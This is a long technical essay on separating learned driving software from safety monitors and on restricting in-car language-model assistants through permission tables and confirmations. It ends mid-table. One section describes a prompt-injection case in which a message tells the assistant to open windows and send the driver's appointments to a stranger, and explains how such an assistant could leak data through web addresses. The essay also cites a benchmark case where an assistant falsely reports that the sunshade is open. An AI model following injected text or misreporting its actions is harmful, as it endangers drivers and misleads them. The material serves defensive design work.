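Having a car wait for a person works for one car after a crash, but much less well when hundreds of cars need an answer at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. From about 5 p.m. they sent far more requests than usual, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

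Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 per cent of these the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve manually.

Even a small share of long stops can do serious harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way, a public transport vehicle delayed by 41 minutes, and a car that blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency accepts that it is hard to separate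 the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights were the main contributors to the gridlock.

With a fixed number of staff, the number of waiting cars can grow much faster than the fleet. Suppose each car drives for an average of 10 minutes before it needs an answer, and the staff can answer 60 requests a minute. At full capacity, the staff keep 60 × 10 = 600 cars moving, and the rest wait. With 800 cars, 200 are waiting, for about 3.3 minutes each. Doubling the fleet to 1,600 leaves 1,000 waiting, five times as many, for nearly 17 minutes each. In reality it could be worse, because stopped robotaxis can block others, as Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed in images from that night.

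Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer of them. Cars should also be able to clear a junction without a reply when their own sensors show it is safe. Firefighters need a way to move a stopped car even when the hotline is busy.

A stoppage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 was more abrupt. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped that evening, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. The stoppage trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, suggests in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi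 outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation, but this is an opinion, not the result of an investigation.

Privately owned cars can stop together too. If a car's monitor compares wheel speeds with satellite positioning on the motorway, a single radio jammer beside the road could trigger the fallback in every passing car. The engineer should therefore work out how many cars each trigger could affect at once. When the satellite signal disappears but the wheel sensor readings still match, the car should warn the driver and slow down moderately. It should stop in the lane only if it can no longer steer safely to a better place.

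## What isolation costs and when it can be relaxed

Isolation makes the motorway network less useful and more expensive. The network has less information when sensors are withheld from it, and partitions and checks add delay. The monitor sometimes stops the car when nothing is wrong, and the limits on the network's authority rule out manoeuvres that it could have performed safely. The manufacturer also has to buy, power and cool a second computer or sensor.

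Separation also takes engineering work. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, notes that older software often couples safety functions tightly with other functions and must be redesigned to separate them. The processor also loses time whenever it switches between protected regions of memory. ZVEI therefore advises keeping the exchange between separated parts as small as possible, which limits how much a network and its monitor can use each other's data.

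### A delivery robot that lost a third of its speed

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of performance in simulation. A delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. A learned controller steered it, and a simple fallback limited to 0.5 metres per second took over when the robot's position or heading was too far off. Each controller made 30 runs of a 70-metre track with sharp corners.

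| Controller | Average speed | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Learned controller with override | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
| Fallback alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| A standard conventional controller | 0.949 m/s | 0.734 m |

The override kept the robot within its limit but cut its speed by a third. The protected robot was barely faster than the fallback driving alone, and it strayed further from the path. The standard controller was faster than the learned one and stayed within the limit without any override, so there was no reason to use a learned component on this track. On a gently curving track, the override barely slowed the robot, and the learned controller was about 9 per cent faster than the fallback.

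Much of the loss came from the rule for returning control to the learned controller. After each override, the fallback kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in the researchers' simulations. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers 6.2 metres in that time, most of a straight section of 7.5 to 10 metres. The learned controller therefore regained control shortly before the next corner. Jäger and colleagues suggest allowing some faster switches as long as the average interval between switches stays long enough.

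The switching threshold can be less cautious too, but that takes more computation. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026), conditions that engineers work out in advance need little computation to check but can be very conservative, while other designs do the proof during operation.

Some of the caution was useful, however. Jäger and colleagues also tested a learned controller whose training they had stopped early. With the override, it strayed up to 0.936 metres, although no simulated recovery from the safe region had exceeded 0.681 metres. The corners had produced situations that the analysis left out. If an engineer had treated the 0.319 metres between the simulated maximum and the limit as waste and moved the threshold outwards, the robot could have crossed the limit.

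### Plotting completed trips against harm

To compare levels of isolation, an engineer can test each design on the same trips and plot harm on the horizontal axis and completed trips on the vertical axis. Good designs are near the top left. If one design completes at least as many trips as another and causes no more harm, the engineer can discard the other. The plot should include the unprotected network and the fallback alone, because a protected network that does no better than its fallback isn't worth the risk.

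*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses three measures that can be read from this plot. Residual hazard is a design's position on the harm axis. Safety gain is the design's distance to the left of the unprotected network, and availability cost is its distance below that network.

Tsai and Hariri provide data for such a plot in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They simulated 108 trips for each of six designs and injected faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted zone. Without protection, the car completed 44 per cent of trips and entered a restricted zone in 31 per cent. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety left both figures unchanged. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip raised completion to 73 per cent and cut zone violations to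 15 per cent. More protection can therefore improve both measures if the monitor checks for the faults that occur.

The best design failed on 30 trips. Each time, the fallback had already taken over but could not prevent the failure, so a more capable fallback would probably have helped more than a more sensitive monitor.

The test also needs trips without faults, or it will miss many unnecessary interventions. On fault-free trips, Tsai and Hariri's monitor rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends counting false alarms as events per unit of driving time, since one confusing scene can set off several alarms in a row. It also warns that 50 minutes of recorded driving is too little to measure a rate of one per hour. Even with no false alarms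 in that time, the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per hour at 95 per cent confidence.

### The Synergistic Simplex experiments

In *Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, Bansal and colleagues tested whether a monitor can use some of the network's outputs and still keep its safety guarantee. They compared three designs in the driving simulator CARLA. The first was an end-to-end model, TransFuser++, without protection. The second added the Perception Simplex monitor, which is strictly separated from the network and finds obstacles with geometry and lidar. The third let that monitor also use the network's lane estimates, so that it could simply release the accelerator when the network missed an obstacle in the next lane.

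To simulate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. The weather was clear, there was no other traffic, and the lidar scanned twice a second. They tested each design 10 times with the obstacle in the car's lane and 10 times with it in the next lane, close to the car's lane.

| Design | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in lane: runs completed | Next lane: runs completed | Next lane: average time |
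|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a monitor | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Strict separation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Monitor with lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

When the obstacle was in the lane, the car always hit it with the unprotected network and always stopped with either protected design. The researchers ended each run once the car stopped, so the results for the protected designs don't show whether it could have continued afterwards.

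No design hit the obstacle when it was in the next lane, but strict separation completed 10 per cent of the runs and sharing completed 70 per cent. If both designs were equally likely to finish, a gap this large would appear in only about 2 per cent of such experiments. The times are less informative because the 15.30 seconds comes from a single run, and the unprotected network was faster partly because it exceeded the speed at which the monitor can guarantee a stop.

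The 10 per cent figure overstates how much strict separation would hinder everyday driving. The network missed the obstacle in every run, and the strict monitor is meant to brake only when that happens. When Bansal and colleagues tested Perception Simplex without injected faults in their earlier study, an obstacle in the next lane slowed the car only slightly. That version also checked whether the obstacle could reach the car's planned path, while the 2026 study describes the baseline as treating the whole field of view like the car's own lane. With its own lane lines, a strict monitor might let the car complete many more runs.

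### Sending the monitor's constraints to the planner

The monitor can also send information to the network's side. When it rejects a path, it can send the planner its constraints, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and request a new path. It checks the new path too, and the fallback takes over if that path fails. The study proves that the resulting action is always safe, provided that the check never accepts an unsafe action and a safe fallback is always available.

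TransFuser++ cannot accept such constraints, so the researchers tested them with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. With a missed obstacle in the lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74 per cent). They contrast this with zero completed runs in CARLA, but the planner and simulator differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints. They did not test both directions of sharing in one system.

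The method worked when the planner started changing lanes before the car reached the point where the monitor had to brake. On the motorway, the fallback needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If replanning takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 9 metres, and it covers 3 more between checks. The monitor therefore has to send its constraints at least 102 metres before the obstacle. A radar that detects a stopped lorry at 150 metres leaves enough room.

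This is the safer way to share information because the monitor does not have to rely on anything from the network. An engineer choosing an end-to-end model should check whether the model can accept constraints.

### Which outputs the monitor may use

Letting the monitor use the network's outputs requires more care. Bansal and colleagues represent the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it, and give each arrow a probability that a fault will pass along it. The graph has no loops, and every path ends at the final driving command. Whether the monitor may use an output depends on how that output is connected to the obstacle detector.

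| Connection to the network's obstacle detector | Example | May the monitor rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| No path of arrows in either direction | Lane estimates | Yes |
| The detector depends on it | Image preprocessing | No |
| It depends on the detector | Planned path | Not under this proof |

The study's theorem for the first row proves that the guarantee still holds if only the obstacle detector fails.

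Image preprocessing is different because one fault there can make the network miss an obstacle and also mislead the monitor. Suppose a missed obstacle causes a crash 80 per cent of the time without a monitor, and the fault misleads the monitor 20 per cent of the time. The probability of a crash is then 16 per cent (0.8 × 0.2), compared with zero under strict separation.

If the monitor relied on the planned path, it would create a loop, which the proof does not cover. The monitor can still check the path against its own view of the road.

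### When two functions fail together

Suppose lane estimation and obstacle detection fail at the same time. Let f₁ be the probability that the wrong lane estimate alone causes a crash, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle causes a crash when there is no monitor, and f₃ the probability that the wrong lane estimate makes the monitor ignore the obstacle. With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.2, the study's formulas give the following results.

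| Design | Formula | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Strict separation | f₁ | 0.50 |
| Monitor with lane estimates | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ = 0.5 + 0.16 − 0.08 | 0.58 |
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ = 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.4 | 0.90 |

The subtracted terms avoid counting a crash twice when either fault would have caused it. Sharing adds 0.08 to the probability of a crash, so its overall effect depends on how often the two faults coincide.

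Suppose a fleet passes a million obstacles in the next lane and meets a million in its own, and the network misses one in 1,000 of each. At the rates from the CARLA experiment, strict separation causes 900 unnecessary stops and sharing causes 300. If one in 100 of these stops leads to a rear-end crash, strict separation causes 9 crashes and sharing causes 3.

Now suppose the lane estimate is wrong for one obstacle in 1,000. If these errors are unrelated to whether an obstacle is missed, both errors occur for only one of the million obstacles in the car's own lane. Sharing then adds 0.08 crashes, for a total of about 3, compared with 9 for strict separation. But if the lane estimate is wrong for a tenth of the missed obstacles, both errors occur for 100 obstacles. Sharing then adds 8 crashes, for a total of 11, which is more than the 9 for strict separation.

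### Shared layers and other weak points

The study treats two functions as independent if neither depends on the other, so functions that share layers in an end-to-end model can still count as independent. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) introduced TransFuser++, which uses an encoder to turn sensor data into internal features. The encoder is first trained to label the scene and locate vehicles at the same time. An error in it can therefore affect both the lane estimates and the obstacle list.

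*Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested attacks on another driving network with a shared encoder. An attack on one task also affected the others. Ordinary errors may spread less than deliberate attacks, but the experiment shows that tasks with separate outputs can still fail together.

In the study's own graph, the obstacle detector depends on the encoder, so the monitor may not use the encoder's output directly. Yet the rule allows the monitor to use a lane estimate calculated from that output, and the estimate can contain the same fault. To rule this out, the two functions would also need to share no source of faults.

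One possible remedy is to give each sensor its own encoder, as *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* proposes. The monitor would have to take its lane estimate from one encoder, before the model combines the encoders' outputs, and the obstacle detector from another. Even then, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns that using different types of sensor can reduce common causes of poor performance but cannot eliminate them.

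The researchers also assume that the lane estimates are correct in their tests, so they never measured f₃. They compare this to assuming that the brakes work, but engineers can verify brakes to ASIL D and can't do this for the network. If an end-to-end model's planned path does not depend on its lane output, a wrong lane output is harmless by itself, so f₁ is zero. With both faults, sharing would then raise the probability of a crash from zero under strict separation to 0.16.

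Finally, the guarantee still covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it excludes a car cutting in from the next lane. If that car is half a metre from the line and moving sideways at 1 metre per second, it crosses the line in 0.5 seconds, which is the interval between two of the study's lidar scans. Before the car crosses, the monitor would only have released the accelerator.

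### Do the standards prohibit sharing?

Bansal and colleagues state that safety standards prohibit the safety layer from using unverifiable information from a learned component. They cite ISO 26262 and the aviation software standard DO-178C, but no clause of either. Their statement is too broad for ISO 26262.

The standard lets software of different grades share a system if there is freedom from interference, and part 9 of ISO (2018) gives criteria for this. ZVEI describes how safety data can pass through QM software if the receiver checks it. For example, a speed of zero is implausible if the previous message, 20 milliseconds earlier, gave 100 km/h.

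The lane estimate raises a further problem because the network creates the data. A checksum shows that the estimate arrived unchanged, but not that the lines are in the right place. The estimate also determines whether the monitor brakes, so it is part of the safety function, and ZVEI says that QM software must not perform safety functions. ISO 26262 doesn't ban all sharing, but the study's use of lane estimates would be hard to justify with a QM network. The engineer would need an independent check that itself meets the safety requirement, such as comparing the lane lines with a map.

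### Three positions on separation

Supporters of strict separation point out that nobody can verify the network. In their earlier study, Bansal and colleagues argue that mixing navigation with collision avoidance leaves the safety problem "entangled and convoluted". With a separate, analysable monitor, engineers can calculate in advance how each sensor or software setting affects safety. The monitor's guarantee also still holds after the manufacturer retrains the network, as long as the monitor uses none of the network's outputs.

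Several of the same researchers now favour controlled sharing. In *Synergistic Simplex* they call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck and argue that high performance and strong guarantees "need not be competing objectives". In their view, engineers can relax separation for any exchange that provably preserves the guarantee.

A third position is to rely mainly on a well-tested end-to-end model, with few external checks. Its supporters argue that hand-written interfaces and rules discard information and that a model drives best when training can adjust every part of it. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* offers some evidence for the second claim. Freezing TransFuser++'s pretrained encoder and training only the rest of the model lowered its driving score from 54 to 44. A fixed monitor can also override good decisions that its designers did not foresee.

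Waymo accepts part of this argument. It prefers fewer, larger models because they let "the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". But it rejects a pure end-to-end design as a black box and calls its separate validation layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, "non-negotiable". This layer also uses AI, so it does not meet the strict position's requirement that engineers be able to fully analyse the monitor. As with its choice of sensors, we can learn little from Waymo's overall record about how the main models would drive without the checks.

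The choice between using a monitor and relying on a well-tested network alone depends on which would lead to fewer crashes. Suppose the monitor brakes unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 causes a crash. The monitor then causes one crash in a million hours and is worth keeping if it prevents more than that. Showing that the network alone would cause fewer than one crash in a million hours takes about three million hours of driving without a crash, or 125 days for a thousand cars driving day and night. A large company could do this for each major version of its network. It could also leave the monitor on during the test and count the overrides that prevented a crash.

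If the monitor fails this comparison, engineers should try to improve it before removing it. Halving its unnecessary stops halves the crashes it causes, while removing it leaves the car with no protection when the network encounters something the test did not include.

### Relaxing isolation on the motorway

The separation of memory and processor time should stay in place, because the monitor can receive a lane estimate as an ordinary message. Giving the network access to the monitor's memory would add risk without preventing any unnecessary stops.

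To reduce those stops, the engineer should first give the monitor its own lane lines from lidar or a map. If there are still too many stops, the engineer should send the monitor's constraints to the planner. The monitor should use the network's lane estimates only as a last resort, and only after tests show that they are no more likely to be wrong when the network misses an obstacle. If the lane estimates are normally wrong one time in 1,000, the engineer would expect about one wrong estimate among 1,000 missed obstacles. If there were 100, the two outputs would be failing together far too often.

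Even if the estimates pass this test, the monitor should use them only while they agree with the map or lidar to within a set distance, such as 0.3 metres. Otherwise it should ignore them and brake as it would under strict separation.

When a delivery robot moving at walking pace stops unnecessarily, it usually loses a few seconds and endangers nobody behind it. Relaxing the separation would therefore mainly save time, so strict separation is the better default unless the robot stops so often that it can't finish its deliveries.

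## Applying the steps to a language-model assistant in the cabin

The motorway network has two outputs, a torque and a target speed. A voice assistant built on a language model, a neural network that generates text, can have dozens. The carmaker gives the model a set of tools, functions in the car's software that it calls by writing their names and settings. If a driver says it is foggy and freezing in the car, the assistant can turn up the heat and switch on the defroster. *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026) gives this example in announcing Google's Gemini model for cars. Gemini also finds places to stop, summarises text messages and answers questions from the owner's manual, and Google plans to add email and calendars.

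The same steps apply. The assistant runs on its own computer or partition, has no direct connection to the vehicle's buses, and sends each tool call to the trusted side for checking. The fallback is usually a button or switch that the driver can use instead, so rejecting a call is much less disruptive than overriding the steering. Most of the work is deciding which calls to permit.

### Sorting functions by harm and vehicle state

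The engineer analyses the hazards of each tool separately, because the same model may both tell jokes and unlock the doors. The hazards depend on the vehicle's state as much as on the function. When the boot of a parked car opens, the lid might hit a bystander or a low garage ceiling. At 30 metres per second, the open lid blocks the rear view and luggage can fall in front of other cars. If the engineer grades that hazard ASIL B, the control unit that keeps the latch closed while the car moves has to meet ASIL B, and the language model can stay at QM.

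The table sorts some typical functions into four outcomes.

| Function | Parked | Driving | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the battery level | Allowed | Allowed | A wrong answer |
| Turn on the defroster | Allowed | Allowed | Delay is worse than a mistake |
| Set the temperature | Within limits | Within limits | Extreme heat or cold |
| Open a window | Within limits | Within limits, lower at speed | Noise, rain, children leaning out |
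| Read out a message | Allowed | Allowed | Misleading text in the message |
| Change the destination | Allowed | Needs confirmation | A sudden change of route |
| Send a message | Needs confirmation | Needs confirmation | Private information |
| Open the boot or unlock the doors | Needs confirmation | Never available | Injury, theft, falling luggage |
| Switch off lane keeping | Never available | Never available | The driver should use the switch |
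| Steer, brake, disable an airbag | Never available | Never available | Loss of control, serious injury |

The last row has some experimental support. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested steering by a language model and found shortcomings in the safety argument for it.

"Parked" has to mean that the gear selector is in park and the wheels are still, since a car waiting at a traffic light may move off at any moment. The trusted side reads both signals itself rather than relying on the model's description of them. It checks them again after the driver confirms, because the car may have started moving while the driver was answering.

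### Why instructions to the model are not enough

A carmaker could write this table into the model's instructions and leave the decision to the model. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make such decisions. Each of its 202 scenarios gives a command, the speaker, the vehicle's state and the available tools. The model must choose one of seven responses: carry out the command, refuse, ask what the speaker meant, ask for confirmation, leave the action to the driver's controls, respond to an emergency, or make no tool call because the required tool is missing.

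The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose correctly in 89.1 per cent of the scenarios. In 161 scenarios, the model should not have carried out the command immediately. The three strongest models carried it out immediately in two or three of these scenarios, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so in 22.

The researchers also gave an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, three different sets of instructions.

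| Instructions | Allowed commands refused (of 41) | Other commands wrongly carried out (of 161) |
|---|---|---|
| List of the seven responses only | 37 | 3 |
| General safety advice | 41 | 0 |
| Detailed rules | 17 | 6 |

The general advice looks perfectly safe only because the model refused every command it should have carried out. The detailed rules made the model more useful, but also led it to carry out more commands it should have refused. The researchers tested only this model, and stronger ones may respond differently to the same instructions.

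The scenarios are not a sample of real requests, so these figures don't predict how often a car would make such mistakes. The researchers also chose the correct answers themselves and assumed that the car had understood the words and identified the speaker. Even a model with no wrong executions in 161 scenarios could have a true error rate of up to 1.8 per cent on similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. A permission table in ordinary code is much easier to verify. A table covering 30 functions, six vehicle states and four kinds of speaker has 720 entries, and a program can test them all after every update. Afroze and colleagues likewise conclude that an independent check is needed between the model and the vehicle's functions.

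### How Android grants access to the car

Android Automotive, Google's operating system for built-in car displays, already separates the assistant from the functions it controls. The assistant is an app. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Fulfill commands*, it uses a system service to read and set "vehicle properties", such as whether the air conditioning is on, and needs different permissions for different properties.

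The Android Open Source Project lists separate permissions for controlling the climate, doors, windows, seats, mirrors and exterior lights. It also lists permissions for switching off stability control and disabling a seat's airbag. Any app can get permission to read the outside temperature, but it needs the user's consent to read the speed. The control permissions are available only to apps signed with the system's own key or to privileged apps that come with the car. The Android Open Source Project's *Privileged permission allowlist* explains that manufacturers can grant these permissions explicitly in configuration files. A carmaker can therefore give the assistant the climate permission and withhold the airbag permission, and neither the driver's requests nor the model's output can change those permissions.

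The app also has to check whether the car has a function. In Google's sample code for air conditioning, the app looks up the property first and responds with an apology if the car doesn't offer it. Ordinary code makes this check, so the model can't invent a function the car lacks.

However, these permissions do not depend on the vehicle's state. An app with the door permission has it at any speed, so the carmaker has to add the speed condition in the software below Android or in the door's control unit. Permissions can also be too broad, since a single one covers the whole climate system. COVESA, an industry alliance for vehicle software, asks in its *Android Vehicle Data Requirements* for each property to have its own read and write permissions.

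The number of functions an assistant can control is likely to grow. 9to5Google reports that Google is extending Android Automotive to the "non-safety parts of vehicles", which might let assistants control more of those parts. A carmaker should not rely on the "non-safety" label for a part like the boot lid, because opening it is fairly harmless in a car park but dangerous on a motorway.

### Ambiguous requests and missing functions

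*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) measures how often an assistant makes a permitted but wrong call when it has to hold a conversation and use tools. The simulated car has 58 tools and 19 rules, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof, and a second language model plays the driver. Of the 240 tasks, 100 are ordinary requests. In another 90, the researchers removed a tool, a setting or a piece of data, so the assistant has to admit that it can't do what the driver wants. The other 50 are ambiguous, and the assistant should use stored preferences or the car's state to resolve the ambiguity if it can, and otherwise ask the driver.

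The table gives the share of tasks that three of the models completed correctly in all three attempts.

| Model | Ordinary | Missing function or data | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% |

GPT-5 solved 68 per cent of the ambiguous tasks at least once, so it often found the right approach but did not use it reliably. About 90 per cent of the failures the researchers analysed in these tasks happened because GPT-5 acted before it had enough information. The simulated driver alone caused some failures, which lowered GPT-5's scores by 6 to 9 percentage points in a related test with five attempts.

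The CAR-bench website gives an example of a failure with a missing function. The driver asks the assistant to open the sunroof halfway, which requires opening the sunshade first, but the sunshade tool is missing. The assistant opens the sunroof anyway and tells the driver that the sunshade is open too.

The problem persists in newer models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on 73.5 per cent of the tasks with something missing, but on only 39.3 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Giving it written guidance based on its earlier successes and failures raised its score on ambiguous tasks to 94.6 per cent, but they had developed the guidance on the same tasks. In a competition with 30 hidden tasks, the guidance raised the newer GPT-5.6-Sol from 15 solved tasks to 21, which was enough to win.

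Two other entries moved the rules into code. In *Policy as Code*, Matveev (2026) built them into the tools, so that a call to switch on the fog lights always runs the associated safety check. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved 18 of the 30 hidden tasks with this setup, compared with 4 for the organisers' basic version. Matveev also changed how the model calls its tools, so moving the rules into code does not account for the whole gain.

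*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a check on each proposed action before it takes effect. Like the recoverability condition, the check depends on the state the action would lead to. One rule requires the car to close any window that is more than 20 per cent open when the air conditioning comes on. If the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10 per cent open, the assistant must close the first two. A language model translates the written rules into code, so an engineer should review the code before relying on it for safety.

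Their system solved 70 per cent of the hidden tasks in which something was missing, but only 40 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Code can check whether a tool exists and whether the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but it can't tell whether the assistant should have asked. The permission table should therefore not depend on the model noticing an ambiguity. The trusted side should always require confirmation for actions where a wrong guess could do harm. If a wrong guess would only open a window too far, the driver can correct it.

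Real conversations may also expose failures that a fixed set of tasks misses. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) tested an industrial assistant with six different models. A simulated driver that used strategies to provoke errors uncovered 2.96 times as many types of failure per conversation as one that did not.

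### Instructions hidden in messages and web pages

CAR-bench's simulated drivers make honest requests, but an assistant that reads messages and web pages also receives text from strangers. The model processes the carmaker's instructions, the driver's words and the text of a message as one sequence. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model learns to treat the parts differently only through training, and it doesn't always do so. If a message contains a sentence that looks like a command, the model may act on it as if the driver had given it, a problem called prompt injection.

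Suppose a driver asks for a summary of a message that tells the assistant to open all the windows and send the driver's appointments to an unknown number. The permission table limits what the message can do to the car, because the windows open only as far as the current speed allows and the boot stays shut. The trusted side can also disable every tool that controls the car or sends data while the model is processing outside text, since a summary needs none of them. The message stays in the conversation, so the block has to last until the software removes the text from the model's input. Replying to the message during the block requires an exception, with confirmation.

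The vehicle's software should write the confirmation question itself, using the recipient and content of the actual tool call. If the model writes the question, it might ask whether to continue reading and treat the driver's "yes" as permission to send the appointments. A steering-wheel button is a better way to confirm than speech, because text in a message cannot press it.

Reading can leak data too. An assistant that can open any web address can put a calendar entry into the address, which sends the entry to whoever runs the site. Limiting the assistant to a fixed list of services mostly prevents this. The assistant should also receive microphone sound only after the driver activates it. Android's guidelines require assistants to use a "tap-to-read" procedure for incoming messages, which gives the driver some control over what the assistant reads. Even with these measures, a message can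 still cause the assistant to give a false summary.

### What the restrictions cost the driver

Every confirmation takes time and attention. Suppose a driver makes 20 requests on a trip and each confirmation takes 4 seconds. Confirming all of them takes 80 seconds, during which a car on the motorway travels 2.4 kilometres. If only three need confirmation, the total is 12 seconds. Drivers who have to confirm everything will probably also start saying yes without listening, so the confirmations will no longer protect anyone.

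Slow checks cause a similar problem. Bouchekir and colleagues' system took 19.2 seconds per turn and the organisers' basic version took 3.2, although the two probably used different models. In Kirmayr and colleagues' test, GPT-5 alone took 22.7 seconds per call. A permission table adds almost no delay, because looking up an entry takes far less than a millisecond.

A missing function can also be dangerous. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the windows are fogging up and the driver can't see well. The rules require a higher fan speed when the defroster is on, but the fan tool is missing, so the assistant refuses to turn on the defroster. The benchmark counts this as a success because the assistant is honest about its limits, but the driver now has to find the control by hand with the windscreen still fogged. It would be better to offer one defroster tool and let the climate control unit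 set the fan. Kirmayr and colleagues also suggest moving some automatic adjustments out of the assistant and into the vehicle's own software.

Carmakers can use records of drivers' responses to remove confirmations that achieve little. If drivers reject one destination change in 500, and each confirmation takes about four seconds, they spend about 33 minutes on confirmations to prevent one mistake that they could correct with a sentence. Destination changes can then move to "allowed". Opening the boot should still require confirmation, even if drivers reject it just as rarely, because one mistaken opening could injure someone behind the car.

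## Testing that the isolation holds and keeping it after updates

A manufacturer can install every measure described so far and still leave a way for the motorway network to disable the brakes. An assessor independent of the team that built the design looks for such routes, then causes faults on purpose to see how the trusted side responds. The assessor has to repeat some of these tests whenever the network changes.

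### Listing every path

The list can start from documents that many manufacturers already have to produce. For vehicles that drive themselves, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a list and a diagram of the driving system's interconnections. For systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the manufacturer to show how the system connects to the rest of the vehicle.

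Diagrams of how the learned component is isolated can leave out paths that carry no driving data. A technician's tool on the diagnostic port may be able to reset a control unit, and an update may replace the software of both the learned component and its monitor. Two computers may share a fuse, a cooling fan or a clock signal. Some paths involve no hardware. If engineers tune the monitor on recordings of the learned component's driving, both may perform poorly in a situation missing from those recordings.

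The assessor can check the list against a running car by recording every message on each bus for several days and tracing each one to its sender. Switching off one component at a time and noting what else stops will reveal other connections. The assessor then tests each path separately.

| Path | What the assessor does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Command link | Sends wrong, late, missing and extreme commands | The trusted side rejects them or switches to the fallback in time |
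| Shared chip | Runs every core, device and GPU at full load | The monitor's slowest response meets its deadline |
| Shared sensor | Freezes it, covers it or adds an offset | The monitor detects the fault or uses another source |
| Power and cooling | Cuts the network's supply, then heats the computer to its rated maximum | The trusted side keeps steering and braking |
| Diagnostic port | Requests a reset at 30 metres per second | The trusted side refuses |
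| Updates | Interrupts an installation, then installs a network that nobody has tested with this monitor | The car keeps the old versions or does not offer automated driving |

### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers call this method fault injection. It is easiest to apply at the boundary where the network's output reaches the trusted side. A test program replaces the network's output with its own, so the assessor doesn't need to know how the network works.

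For the motorway network, a wrong command could be a torque to the right on a straight road, and a late one could be a correct torque based on an image 300 milliseconds old. To test a missing command, the program could stop sending in the middle of a bend. Extreme commands should include meaningless values, such as "not a number", a special code many programs use for an impossible result like zero divided by zero. Comparing this code with any limit gives "false", so a limiter that blocks torques above 300 or below −300 units would let it through.

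If the monitor checks every 100 milliseconds, an injected fault goes unnoticed for longest when it begins just after a check. Suppose the hardest cases are faults in the first 5 milliseconds after a check. A randomly timed fault has a one-in-20 chance of being one of them, so ten random injections have only a 40 per cent chance of including any. It is better to inject faults at set points throughout the cycle, while the car is close to the limit of what it can recover from and the chip is fully loaded. In security tests, the attacker should start with full control of the network's operating system, which the rover's simulated attacker did not have.

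The assessor counts missed hazards, which are injected faults that the trusted side fails to handle. Separate trips without injected faults show how often the trusted side intervenes unnecessarily. The manufacturer should set limits for both before the test.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a test of n runs ends without a collision. If the true probability of a collision is p per run, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

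p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a collision | Upper bound on the probability per run |
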